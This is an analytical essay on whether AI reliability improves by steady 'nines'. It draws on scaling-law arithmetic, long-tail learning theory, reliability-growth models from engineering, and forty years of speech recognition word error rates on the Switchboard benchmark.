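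Nines that arrive at equal intervals can therefore depend on rapidly growing spending. Suppose that a = 0.5, compute grows fivefold a year, and its price halves every two years. In the 2.9 years that a nine takes, compute rises 100-fold and its price falls to about 37% of what it was, so the cost of a training run rises 37-fold. If the run that reached the first nine cost $10 million, the run for the second costs $370 million, for the third about $14 billion and for the fourth about $510 billion. A chart of the failure rate over time would show the same straight line throughout, even though the fourth nine cost about 50,000 times as much as the first.

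### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Under the same formula, the pattern breaks quickly when compute growth changes. The table starts from a system with 90% success in year 0 and again assumes a = 0.5, so each additional nine takes 100 times as much compute.

| Growth in compute | 99% success | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold every year | Year 2.9 | Year 5.7 | Year 8.6 |
| Fivefold for three years, then doubling every year | Year 2.9 | Year 9.3 | Year 16 |
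| Fivefold in the first year, then the same absolute increase every year | Year 25 | Year 2,500 | Year 250,000 |
| Fivefold in the first year, then each year's multiple is the square root of the last | Never | Never | Never |

In the second row, compute still doubles annually, but the forecast from the first nine is wrong by almost four years for 99.9%. In the third row, compute grows roughly in proportion to the years elapsed, so the failure rate follows a power law in time. In the last row, compute grows 5-fold, then 2.2-fold, then 1.5-fold, and never exceeds 25 times its starting level, so the failure rate can't fall below 2%.

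Some slowing may already have happened in *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. According to Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the growth of pre-training compute stalled, and since late 2024 developers have put their additional compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning during use. If he is right, the compute needed for each additional nine in those two uses now matters more than Kaplan's exponent.

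### Choosing better training data

Hestness and colleagues suggested that a model would have to extract more information from each additional example to do better than the power law, and that filtering the data might help. Random examples become less useful as a model improves, because it already handles most of them.

Training only on the examples a model fails on saves at most a factor of about three in compute if the model itself has to find them. Kaplan and colleagues count the backward part of a training step, which adjusts the model, as about twice the compute of the forward part, which only runs it. Training on an example therefore takes about three times as much compute as testing the model on it. If a model fails on one example in 100 and learns only from those failures, training on everything takes the compute of 300 forward passes for each useful example, while testing first and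 training only on the failures takes 103. At one failure in 1,000, the figures are 3,000 and 1,003. The saving is almost threefold in both cases, but the compute needed to find a useful example still rises tenfold with the additional nine. Larger savings require a screening method that uses much less compute than the model itself, or a set of difficult examples that developers can reuse in many training runs.

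Some evidence suggests that data selection can make the curve steeper. *Model Steering* (2025) used an already trained model to decide which image-text pairs a new model should concentrate on, and ImageNet error fell faster with compute than it did under ordinary training. The comparison covered three model sizes and runs of 0.32 to 2.56 billion samples. That eightfold range is narrow for establishing a new exponent, since a single nine takes at least a hundredfold increase in compute.

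### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. RL is a natural way to reduce failures because it optimises task success directly instead of loss. Developers could also scale it up very fast because they started from a low base. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's RL compute rose more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models, and that xAI's rose by a similar factor between Grok-3 and Grok-4.

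That growth can't continue for long without raising total spending. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, 3.75% of its pre-training compute. A 27-fold increase would make RL compute equal to pre-training compute. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as a developer's total compute.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared OpenAI's published benchmark results and estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute (the compute used to run a model) typically takes 10,000 times more RL training compute. If both follow power laws, the RL exponent is half the inference exponent. A nine that takes 100 times more inference compute would therefore take 10,000 times more RL training compute, far beyond the 27-fold increase available from RL's low base.

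Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on RL scaling are thin and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that RL lets a model do tasks it previously couldn't do with any amount of inference, so RL might help with hard cases. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference often seems the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer.

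Controlled experiments show more regular trends, though most measure something other than nines. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained 63 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on over 50,000 mathematics problems and fitted a power law between performance and the resources used. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and settings follow predictable power laws in compute. It cites earlier work on single-agent RL in which the returns themselves were hard to predict because they did not change smoothly.

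*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that the early part of a training run predicts its final performance well, but that each RL method approaches its own ceiling. If a method's ceiling were 97% success, developers would have to switch methods to reach two nines (99%).

### Repeated attempts, with voting or checking

Running a model several times and taking the majority answer can avoid the power law. Suppose each attempt independently fails 10% of the time. The vote fails only if most attempts fail, and the chance of that falls exponentially as the number of attempts grows, as the middle column below shows. In the right-hand column, a single attempt still fails 10% of the time, but 1% of cases are hard ones that the system always gets wrong.

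| Attempts per task | Failure rate, all failures independent | Failure rate, one point from hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.1% |
| 13 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If failures are independent, each additional nine takes about four more attempts, so every nine adds the same amount of compute rather than multiplying it. If some cases are hard, the failure rate stops falling at 1%, and going from nine attempts to 13 uses 44% more compute but barely improves reliability.

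The five-way vote in *The Six Sigma Agent* reduced errors almost as much as it would have if the errors were independent. Voting looks much less effective on office and software tasks. Lee's three-run data suggest that hard cases make up 85% of a system's failures, which is probably an overestimate. At that share, no number of votes could bring a 10% failure rate below 8.5%.

Voting also requires answers that can be compared, and two correct computer programs rarely match line for line. The alternative is to check each attempt and try again if it fails. With a perfect checker and independent attempts that fail 10% of the time, the chance that all k attempts fail is 0.1^k, so each additional attempt adds one nine.

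Real checkers let some wrong answers through. If a checker passes 5% of them, the failure rate settles at about 0.55% however many attempts the system makes. If it passes 1%, the rate settles at about 0.11%. Roughly, the checker's nines add to the model's, and further nines require a better checker. When the checker is another copy of the same model, it may miss the same mistakes the first copy makes, which would shrink the gain further.

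Users pay for this extra compute on every task, while a developer pays for training once. A system costs nine times as much to use for as long as it needs nine attempts per task. Epoch AI's argument that the price of reaching a given capability falls quickly applies here too. If running costs fall tenfold, nine attempts will cost less than one did before, so users will get the extra reliability without paying more.

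## Why rare cases could make each nine slower than the last

Voting and checking do little for the cases that a system always gets wrong, and many of those cases may be rare. The *long tail* is the many kinds of case that are each rare but together common enough to matter, and some people expect progress to stall there. A few kinds of case come up constantly and a great many almost never. A system learns the common kinds first, because its training data contain more of them and its developers see failures on them more often. The remaining failures then come from ever rarer kinds, so each further repair removes fewer failures than the one before.

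For example, suppose the k-th most common kind of case occurs with frequency proportional to 1/k², and the system handles every kind down to some rank and fails on the rest.

| Success rate | Kinds of case it must handle | Frequency of the rarest of them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 1 in 59 |
| 99% | 61 | 1 in 6,100 |
| 99.9% | 608 | 1 in 608,000 |
| 99.99% | 6,079 | 1 in 61 million |

The second nine requires handling 55 more kinds of case, and the third requires handling another 547. Each of those 547 removes about a hundredth as much failure as each of the 55, and developers also have to find examples that are 100 times rarer.

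### Examples that appear only once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, put this argument in mathematical form for image classifiers. He treated each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The bird class, for instance, includes many species, photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. His central assumption is that a model may be unable to classify a subpopulation accurately until it has been trained on at least one example from it.

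In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. If the true frequency of such a subpopulation is near 1/n, it will probably come up again, so memorising its label helps. If it is a far rarer outlier, memorising the label is almost useless. A single example doesn't show which it is, so a model that wants the first benefit has to memorise both. (A fact that appears once in a language model's training text poses a similar problem.)

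Feldman's worked example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of item, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. A model that doesn't fit the training data well has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

Nearly all of that 15% comes from kinds of cases missing from the training set. With ten times as many examples, the share of new cases that belong to a missing kind would fall from 17% to 2.4%, and with 100 times as many it would fall below one in 100,000. Progress speeds up because the list stops at 50,000 kinds, and the training set eventually contains nearly all of them. The stalling argument applies only if the list extends much further than the data.

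Feldman cites some indirect evidence that rare examples matter. Training methods that protect privacy prevent a model from memorising individual labels. One such method reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against 99.2% without it, and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of house numbers, against 92.8%. In both cases the failure rate was about two and a half times as high with the privacy method, although these methods also add noise to training, which may account for some of the gap. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, reports that later experiments on images and text supported Feldman's theory, but that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

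### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used a similar idea to explain why loss follows a power law. They proposed that a network learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call *quanta*. A network either has a given skill or lacks it, it learns the most useful skills first, and the frequency with which prediction calls on the k-th skill is

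p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

A network that has learned only the first n skills still does badly wherever it needs a later one. The frequencies of all the later skills add up to a total roughly proportional to n^(−α), so the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power law in the number of skills learned. The table above shows the case α = 1.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times as large learns ten times as many skills. If the network also needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, the data needed to learn the n-th skill is proportional to 1/p_n, or n^(α+1). Cutting the loss tenfold therefore takes 10^(1/α) times the parameters and 10^(1+1/α) times the data. With α = 1, that is 10 times the parameters and 100 times the data. In this model, a tenfold cut takes more than ten times the data however quickly the frequencies drop off.

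Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks to check the mechanism. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string was odd or even. They set the subtasks' frequencies with α = 0.4. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. At that value of α, cutting the loss tenfold would take about 316 times as many skills and 3,200 times as much data.

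The results for real language were less tidy. The researchers tested the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of text. Loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 across the first six models, but the largest model was off the trend. For most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that most predictions draw on several skills. The researchers reported only tentatively that skill frequencies in the training text roughly matched the exponent.

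*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that Michaud's model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. A rival model in the same paper, which seemed closer to published results, gives steps the same exponent as parameters, so a tenfold cut in loss would take a tenth as many steps as Michaud's model predicts. The paper also points out that if skill frequencies were inversely proportional to rank, as in Feldman's example, Michaud's model would predict no gain from larger networks, which is clearly wrong. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derived the power law of skill frequencies from first principles, but its model suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, not strictly one after another.

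### What engineers measured in engines and software

Reliability engineers had plotted this kind of slowdown decades earlier. In *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, Duane (1964) studied five types of mechanical and electromechanical system, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. Engineers ran each system, fixed what broke and ran it again, and the systems improved at similar rates during development. When Duane plotted the cumulative failure rate against the cumulative running time on logarithmic scales, the points formed a straight line, which means the failure rate was a power law in running time.

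*Duane plots*, from the American standards institute NIST, gives a rule of thumb from many industries that the slope of that line is between 0.3 and 0.6. At those slopes, cutting the failure rate tenfold takes 46 to 2,200 times the running time so far. The exponent of 0.53 in Littlewood and Strigini's command and control system is in the same range.

In NIST's example, a 1,500-hour test had eight failures, which gives a slope of 0.437 and a final rate of one failure every 333 hours. Another nine would take about 194 times as much testing, or 33 years of running one unit continuously.

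The slope also depends on how much effort engineers put into reliability. According to the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a slope of 0.1 is typical when developers pay little attention to reliability, and 0.6 requires a vigorous programme with quick fixes. Small differences in slope can change a forecast a lot. In one of the manual's planning examples, a slope of 0.41 instead of 0.4 cuts the testing needed to reach the target from 9,000 hours to 7,600.

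In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of how unevenly software faults cause failures, using faults that customers had reported in nine large IBM systems. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fewer than 2% caused a failure at least once every five years. In a program with 1,000 faults, 340 of them the rarest kind, repairing all 340 would prevent at most 0.07 failures a year on each machine, while repairing one of the common faults would prevent at least 0.2.

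The faults that testing misses are a third of the total, but they hardly ever cause failures, so they account for much less than a third of those. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, was therefore too pessimistic in arguing from Adams's data that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of a program's failures.

### How slowly the failure rate can fall

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived a limit on how much failure the remaining faults can cause. Suppose a fault causes failures at rate r, and developers repair it as soon as it causes one. The chance that it survives t hours of use undiscovered is e^(−rt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is

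r × e^(−rt)

Common faults contribute little because they are almost certainly gone already, and very rare faults because they hardly ever cause a failure. The product re^(−rt) is largest when its derivative with respect to r, (1 − rt)e^(−rt), is zero. That happens at r = 1/t, so no fault can contribute more than 1/(et), where e ≈ 2.718.

| Fault's own failure rate | Expected failures per million hours, after 1,000 hours of use | After 10,000 hours |
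|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 0.45 | effectively 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 368 | 0.045 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 90 | 37 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 9.9 | 9.0 |

The same arithmetic explains why Feldman cared about subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n. A kind of case with frequency p is missing from n examples with probability close to e^(−pn). If a model fails on the kinds it has not seen, each kind adds about p·e^(−pn) to its expected error, which is largest when p = 1/n.

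If a program starts with N faults, its failure rate after t hours of use is at most N/(et). With 100 faults and 1,000 hours of use, that limit is one failure every 27 hours. The limit is inversely proportional to t, so each additional guaranteed nine takes ten times as much total use.

The failure rate can fall more slowly than 1/t for a while, as it does on Duane's plots, as long as it stays under the limit. It can't do so forever, because the number of faults is finite. Extending Duane's line indefinitely would imply an endless supply of faults.

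The proof assumes that every repair works, that repairs don't affect other faults, and that the pattern of use stays the same. If a repair fails, it only replaces one fault with another, and nearly the same limit soon applies to the new one. If a fault has to cause d failures before anyone diagnoses it, the limit is d times higher. Needing ten failures per diagnosis would make the limit one nine worse, but would not change how much extra use each later nine takes.

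Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with field data on the Tropico-R, a telephone switch developed in Brazil. The time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum. A refined version of the limit, which also used the initial failure rate, predicted reliability to within a factor of three over a range from about one failure a day to about one a year. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they obtained a less pessimistic limit by assuming that the logarithms of the faults' failure rates follow a bell curve, as earlier research had suggested.

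### Equal repairs, unequal searching

Whether each nine takes more work than the last depends on how failures are spread across the remaining faults, and on whether the work is in finding faults or fixing them.

| How common the faults are, from most to least | Repairs for the next nine | Use or testing needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| All equally common | A tenth as many as for the last nine | The same additional amount each time |
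| Each less common than the one before by the same fraction | The same number each time | 10 times the total so far |
| Proportional to 1/rank² | 10 times as many | 100 times the total so far |
| Proportional to 1/rank^1.4 (Michaud's artificial task) | 316 times as many | 3,200 times the total so far |

In the second row, Karpathy's rule is true of repairs. Bishop and Bloomfield show that with this spread of faults, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes the same number of repairs. Every nine would feel like the same amount of work to the engineers, as long as something other than their own work supplied ten times as many hours of running each time.

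Some conventional programs do look like that. In the *Software reliability* experiment, which ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs, the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of errors corrected. Butler and Finelli's debugging data followed the same pattern. But these were small experiments on ordinary code. If the cases an AI system meets follow a power law, as Michaud and colleagues propose for language, the last two rows are the better guide.

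### When use grows exponentially

Bishop and Bloomfield's t measures hours of use, not calendar time. A fault that one machine would encounter once in 5,000 years turns up about twice a year across 10,000 machines. The formula for growing compute also applies to growing use. If the failure rate is inversely proportional to total use, and use doubles every year, each nine takes 3.3 years. At Duane's slopes of 0.3 to 0.6, each nine takes between 5.5 and 11 years.

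This steady pace ends soon after use stops growing. When use has doubled every year for a long time, total use to date equals about two years of use at the current rate. If use then levels off and the failure rate is inversely proportional to total use, the next tenfold drop in the failure rate takes 18 years instead of 3.3, and the one after that takes another 180.

The calculation also assumes that developers learn about the failures. Developers cannot learn from a wrong answer that no user notices, and users may be least able to recognise rare failures in unfamiliar subjects.

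### One improvement can cover many rare cases

The bound assumes that developers repair faults one by one, but a single training run for a larger model can add thousands of skills. The defence manual warns that a major redesign partway through a hardware test programme breaks the slope of a Duane plot, and that engineers then have to start a new line from a new reference point. Likewise, a forecast based on one generation of a model can be wrong for the next.

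Rare cases also don't always require rare skills. There are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers, and most probably appear rarely or never in a training set. A model that learned how to add would need only that one skill, instead of having to memorise a very long tail of individual sums. Michaud and colleagues make this point themselves about large numbers. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples separately can also help a model with cases that combine them.

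Facts are harder to treat this way, because knowing one obscure date doesn't help with another. A larger model can't make up for facts missing from its training text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds on Michaud's theory, assumes that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills.

To find out which description fits language models, one could sort test cases by how often similar cases appear in the training data, then track each group's failure rate over several generations of models. Neither Feldman's theory nor the Pythia experiment includes such a test of successive commercial models. The result would matter for forecasts. Suppose 90% of requests are common types that fail 10% of the time, and that this failure rate halves every six months. Suppose the other 10% are rare types that fail half the time, and that their failure rate halves only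 every two years.

| Year | Failures from common kinds | Failures from rare kinds | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 5% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.56% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 1.25% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 0.002% | 0.63% | 0.63% |

The total halves about every 11 months over the first two years and every 23 months over the last two. Neither group has slowed down, but the rare kinds, which improve more slowly, make up a growing share of what is left. If both groups improved at the same rate, the total would not slow down, however long the tail.

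### New cases keep arriving

The bound also assumes a fixed pattern of use, which few products have. Bishop and Bloomfield analyze a program with several modes of use, each with its own faults. The bound starts over whenever users move into a new mode, and the program's reliability repeatedly drops and recovers until they have tried every mode. In the Tropico-R data, late periods of poor reliability seemed to follow the installation of switches at new sites, where different configurations could trigger previously unseen faults.

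A steady supply of new faults puts a floor under the failure rate. If developers repair each fault after its first failure, every fault that users meet causes exactly one failure, so in the long run failures occur as often as new faults arrive. Suppose changes in the world, such as new laws or new versions of other software, bring 100 new faults a month. With a million requests a month, the failure rate settles near one in 10,000. With ten million, it settles near one in 100,000, because the same 100 failures are spread over more requests.

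More customers don't improve reliability if their requests keep bringing new faults. If every 1,000 requests bring two new faults, the success rate can't settle above 99.8%, however quickly developers fix them. To get past that, developers would have to catch new faults in testing or build a system that handles unfamiliar cases correctly the first time.

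## Speech recognition: forty years of falling word error rates

When users keep bringing new cases, it is hard to tell whether progress has slowed or the tasks have changed. Speech researchers have partly avoided this problem by testing new systems on old recordings. Since the 1980s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded shared speech recordings so that rival laboratories can compare their systems, and NIST has run many of the comparisons.

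The usual measure is the *word error rate*, which is the number of words a recogniser substitutes, drops or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "I think it was on Tuesday" and the recogniser writes "I think is on a Tuesday", it has dropped one word, substituted one and inserted one, so its word error rate is 3/6, or 50%. Inserted words can push the rate above 100%, but at low values it behaves like a failure rate, with each spoken word counting as one attempt.

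Researchers moved to harder speech as their systems improved. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, describe the progression from small vocabularies to newspaper text read aloud, then broadcast news, then telephone conversations, in which people hesitate and correct themselves. According to *Learning string edit distance*, speech recognition systems in summer 1996 got less than 5% of words wrong on read speech and more than 45% wrong on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. That is a difference of about one nine of reliability.

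Switchboard became the standard test. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) describes it as about 300 hours of calls in which 543 speakers of American English discussed an assigned topic. For its 2000 evaluation, NIST used a separate set of calls in two parts, with about 21,400 words from Switchboard-style calls between strangers and about 21,600 words from CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives. Researchers were still using that test more than 20 years later.

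### The Switchboard record

*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) quotes word error rates of 43% for a good system in 1995 and 19.3% for Cambridge University's system in the 2000 evaluation. These figures come from different recordings, but if the recordings were equally hard, the error rate halved about every 4.3 years. Error rates on broadcast news fell at a similar pace, from 16.2% to 13.5% in one year, according to *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998).

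NIST (2000) reports an error rate of 25.4% for Cambridge, not 19.3%, because it combines the two parts of the test. Both figures are right if the system's error rate on CallHome was about 31%.

| Date | Laboratory | Switchboard part | CallHome part | Switchboard halving time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cambridge | 19.3% | about 31% | – |
| 2011 | Microsoft | 15.5% | – | 35 years |
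| 2014 | IBM | 10.4% | 19.1% | 5.2 years |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 14.1% | 2.6 years |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 11.0% | 3.1 years |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 10.3% | 5.4 years |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | – | 3.8 years |
| May 2021 | IBM | 4.3% | 6.8% | 15 years |

The halving times between 2016 and 2017 are rough, because a difference of 0.3 points is only about 64 words.

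By 2010, some writers had given up on the field. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* quotes Robert Fortner's claim that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001", but disagrees with him. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* repeats the claim that accuracy had stopped at 80% and that more data or computing power made no difference. Both claims were exaggerated, since IBM won a 2004 evaluation with a word error rate of 15.2% on newer recordings. But progress on the 2000 test was slow. In 2011, Microsoft's best system of the older kind, trained on 2,000 hours of speech, still had a 17.1% error rate on that test.

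Part of the apparent plateau may come from a lack of measurements. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists its last test on telephone conversations in autumn 2004. From 2005 to 2009 the series covered meetings.

The older systems used a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture to match short slices of sound to parts of words. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced it with a neural network of many layers and cut the word error rate on one set of calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. A follow-up, *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011), reported that the error rate fell from 23.6% to 16.1% on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test, and to 15.5% after adapting the system to each speaker.

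Both kinds of model were trained on the same 309 hours of speech. The number of layers mattered most. A network with one hidden layer had a word error rate of 22.4%, while one with the same number of parameters spread over seven layers had a rate of 17.1%.

IBM reached a word error rate of 8.0% in 2015 with about 2,000 hours of training speech, several kinds of neural network working together, and better models of which words tend to follow one another. Microsoft and IBM then overtook each other until August 2017, when Microsoft announced 5.1%, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record* (2017). Microsoft put the improvement over the previous year at about 12%. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported 4.3% from four networks combined, compared with 4.5% from the best single network.

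### Human parity

In 2015 IBM's researchers put the human error rate at about 4% and extrapolated that machines would match it "within the next decade". Microsoft claimed parity only 17 months later, with an error rate of 5.8%, because it had also raised the estimate of human error.

Xiong and colleagues had found that the 4% figure rested on a "personal communication" that nobody could check. They added the test recordings to the weekly work of a commercial transcription company, without telling the transcribers that this batch was special. The transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, against 5.8% and 11.0% for the machine. On Switchboard, the machine got about 21 fewer words wrong out of 21,400.

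IBM disputed the claim. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, hired three transcribers who had done good work on earlier projects and had a fourth check their transcripts. The three listened to the audio three or four times and spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech. The best had a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system was close to that person on Switchboard's calls between strangers (5.5%) but far behind on CallHome's calls between friends (10.3%). Most of the difference between the two companies' human results on CallHome came from words that Microsoft's transcribers had left out.

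Saon and colleagues also explained why the Switchboard part overstates machines' accuracy. Of its 40 speakers, 36 also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations, and the networks memorise how those speakers talk. IBM's average word error rate was around 8% over six sets of telephone speech, four of which researchers had barely used for a decade.

The 2021 system beat the 5.1% error rate of IBM's best transcriber and matched that person's 6.8% on CallHome. Tüske and colleagues were cautious about this result because of the shared speakers and because they had tuned the system's settings on the same test. They also thought the human error rate might still be an overestimate. On test sets from 2002 and 2004, their system's error rates were 6.3% and 5.2%, compared with 6.0% and 4.7% for people. On the hardest set in their paper, its error rate was 9.0%.

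### Why the measured rate cannot reach zero

Researchers score each recogniser against a human transcript, and human transcribers disagree with one another. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which very careful transcribers differed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick transcribers on 9.6%. If two careful transcripts differ on 4% of words and each is wrong in half of those places, a perfect recogniser would have a word error rate of about 2% against either one.

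Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) measured this effect directly in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*. They paid a professional linguist to correct the reference transcripts, then rescored six systems. Most of the corrections reversed changes made by a NIST script that had expanded every contraction, turning "I'm" into "I am", for example.

| System | Original transcripts | Corrected transcripts | Points removed |
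|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline built with free software | 9.9% | 8.2% | 1.8 |
| IBM, older commercial model | 12.2% | 10.4% | 1.8 |
| Google | 10.9% | 8.7% | 2.2 |
| Amazon | 8.1% | 5.7% | 2.4 |
| Microsoft | 8.0% | 6.1% | 1.9 |
| IBM's 2021 research system | 4.4% | 2.7% | 1.7 |

The correction lowered every system's error rate by about two percentage points, whether the system was good or bad. Those two points were a floor under the measured error, and they made up a growing share of it as systems improved. Wrong answer keys have the same effect on other AI tests. Changes to the treatment of hesitations, "uh-huh" and timing lowered the error rate of IBM's system from the published 4.3% to 2.3%, so nearly half of the published error had come from the test.

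Much lower error rates are possible from the same audio. Faria and colleagues also took their baseline recogniser's alternative guesses for each phrase and picked the one closest to the reference transcript. This cut the error rate to 0.18%. No real system can choose its guesses by looking at the answers, and some phrases had thousands of alternatives, but the result means the correct words were almost always among the candidates.

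### Which shape fits

An exponential curve through the 2000 and 2021 results would halve the error rate about every ten years. The curve would put the rate at about 9% in 2011, when Microsoft's new networks were at 15.5%. A power law starting in the 1990s fits no better, because progress on a power law only slows down, and progress in speech recognition sped up after 2011.

The record fits separate declines, each begun by a new method, better than a single steady one. The older systems improved quickly in the 1990s and then hardly at all. The decline from 2011 to 2017 halved the error rate about every 3.7 years, and it too has since slowed. Extrapolating from either period would have given a wrong forecast. The older systems went from 19.3% to 17.1% in 11 years, and at that pace reaching 5.1% would have taken about 110 more years, but it took six. Extending the 2011–2017 pace would have predicted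 about 2.5% by May 2021, on the original scoring, instead of 4.3%.

The floor accounts for some of the slowdown after 2017. If two points of every score came from the test itself, the real error rate fell from 3.1% to 2.3% between August 2017 and May 2021, which is a halving time of about nine years instead of 15. But the same adjustment shortens the halving time between 2015 and 2017 to about 2.4 years, so progress still slowed almost fourfold. Researchers may also have put less effort into a test that many considered solved.

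Some of the faster earlier progress came from training on more speech. IBM's rapid gain between 2014 and 2015, for example, came partly from using about seven times as much. Among systems trained on only about 300 hours of speech, the best word error rates here are 15.5% in 2011, 10.4% in 2014 and 5.0% in 2021. These rates imply halving times of 5.2 and then 6.6 years, which is much closer to a steady exponential than the full record.

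In 2021, Tüske and colleagues reported that increasing the training speech from 300 hours to 2,000 cut the error rate from 10.0% to 6.8% on CallHome, but only from 5.0% to 4.3% on Switchboard, which consists of calls between strangers. If error falls as a power of the amount of training speech, the CallHome improvement implies an exponent of about 0.2, lower than the 0.3 that Hestness and colleagues found for character errors. At 0.2, another nine, or a tenfold cut in errors, would take 100,000 times as much speech.

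### Speech that the test leaves out

While the Switchboard record stood at about 5%, recognisers did far worse on other people's speech. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five systems and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, as the AI Incident Database records. The gap was just as large for identical phrases, so word choice could not explain it. They traced it to the systems' models of sound and recommended training on more varied speech, including African American Vernacular English. At the 2011 to 2017 rate of improvement, reducing 35% to 19% would take a little over three years.

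The gap between 5% and 19% has several causes, because the speakers in that study and those on Switchboard did different things in different conditions. One cause is probably a mismatch between the training data and the speech the system is used on. Saon and colleagues blamed this mismatch for their system's trouble with CallHome, since nearly all of their training speech came from calls between strangers. Accents, background noise and overlapping speech can cause the same problem when they are rare in the training data.

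Commercial products also had higher error rates than the research record. In tests by Faria and colleagues in early 2022, four commercial systems transcribed whole five-minute recordings with error rates between 4.5% and 9.7%, even with the corrected scoring. IBM's 2.3% came from audio cut into utterances at the places marked in the reference transcript. Cutting the audio the same way for Google's system lowered its error rate from 6.4% to 5.1%, but someone recording a meeting has no reference transcript.

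All of these systems date from 2022 or earlier, so their error rates don't describe the recognisers on sale in 2026. Tüske and colleagues thought their 2021 record had practically reached the limit of the Switchboard test, but in 2025 *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* still recommended Switchboard as a challenging test of spontaneous speech.

### Errors that count the same but matter differently

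Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so a wrong drug name in a doctor's notes counts no more than a missing "uh-huh". The most common mistakes of both machines and people on these calls involve short words such as "it", "and" and "I", and many of them hardly change the meaning. If a recogniser invents a ten-word sentence in a 1,000-word transcript, its word error rate rises by one percentage point, the same as if it had dropped ten harmless words. A system could therefore halve its word error rate while inventing text as often as before.

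People and machines with similar error rates can also make different kinds of errors. In the 2022 comparison, two human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, and the best commercial system had 4.5%. But 97.3% to 97.5% of the words the people wrote were correct, compared with 96.4% of the machine's. People tended to leave words out, which may bother a reader less than a wrong word that looks right.

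Reliability also looks worse when measured over longer stretches of speech. In the 2000 evaluation, Cambridge's system got about a quarter of words wrong but made at least one mistake in 65% of the segments, which averaged about ten words. With a 4.3% error rate per word, a ten-word sentence would contain at least one error 36% of the time if errors were independent. A task that takes an AI agent many steps is more like a long sentence than a single word.

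A speech recogniser does one job, and for two decades its developers could tune it to the same 40 speakers. General AI systems have to handle new kinds of work, though one improvement can help with many of them.

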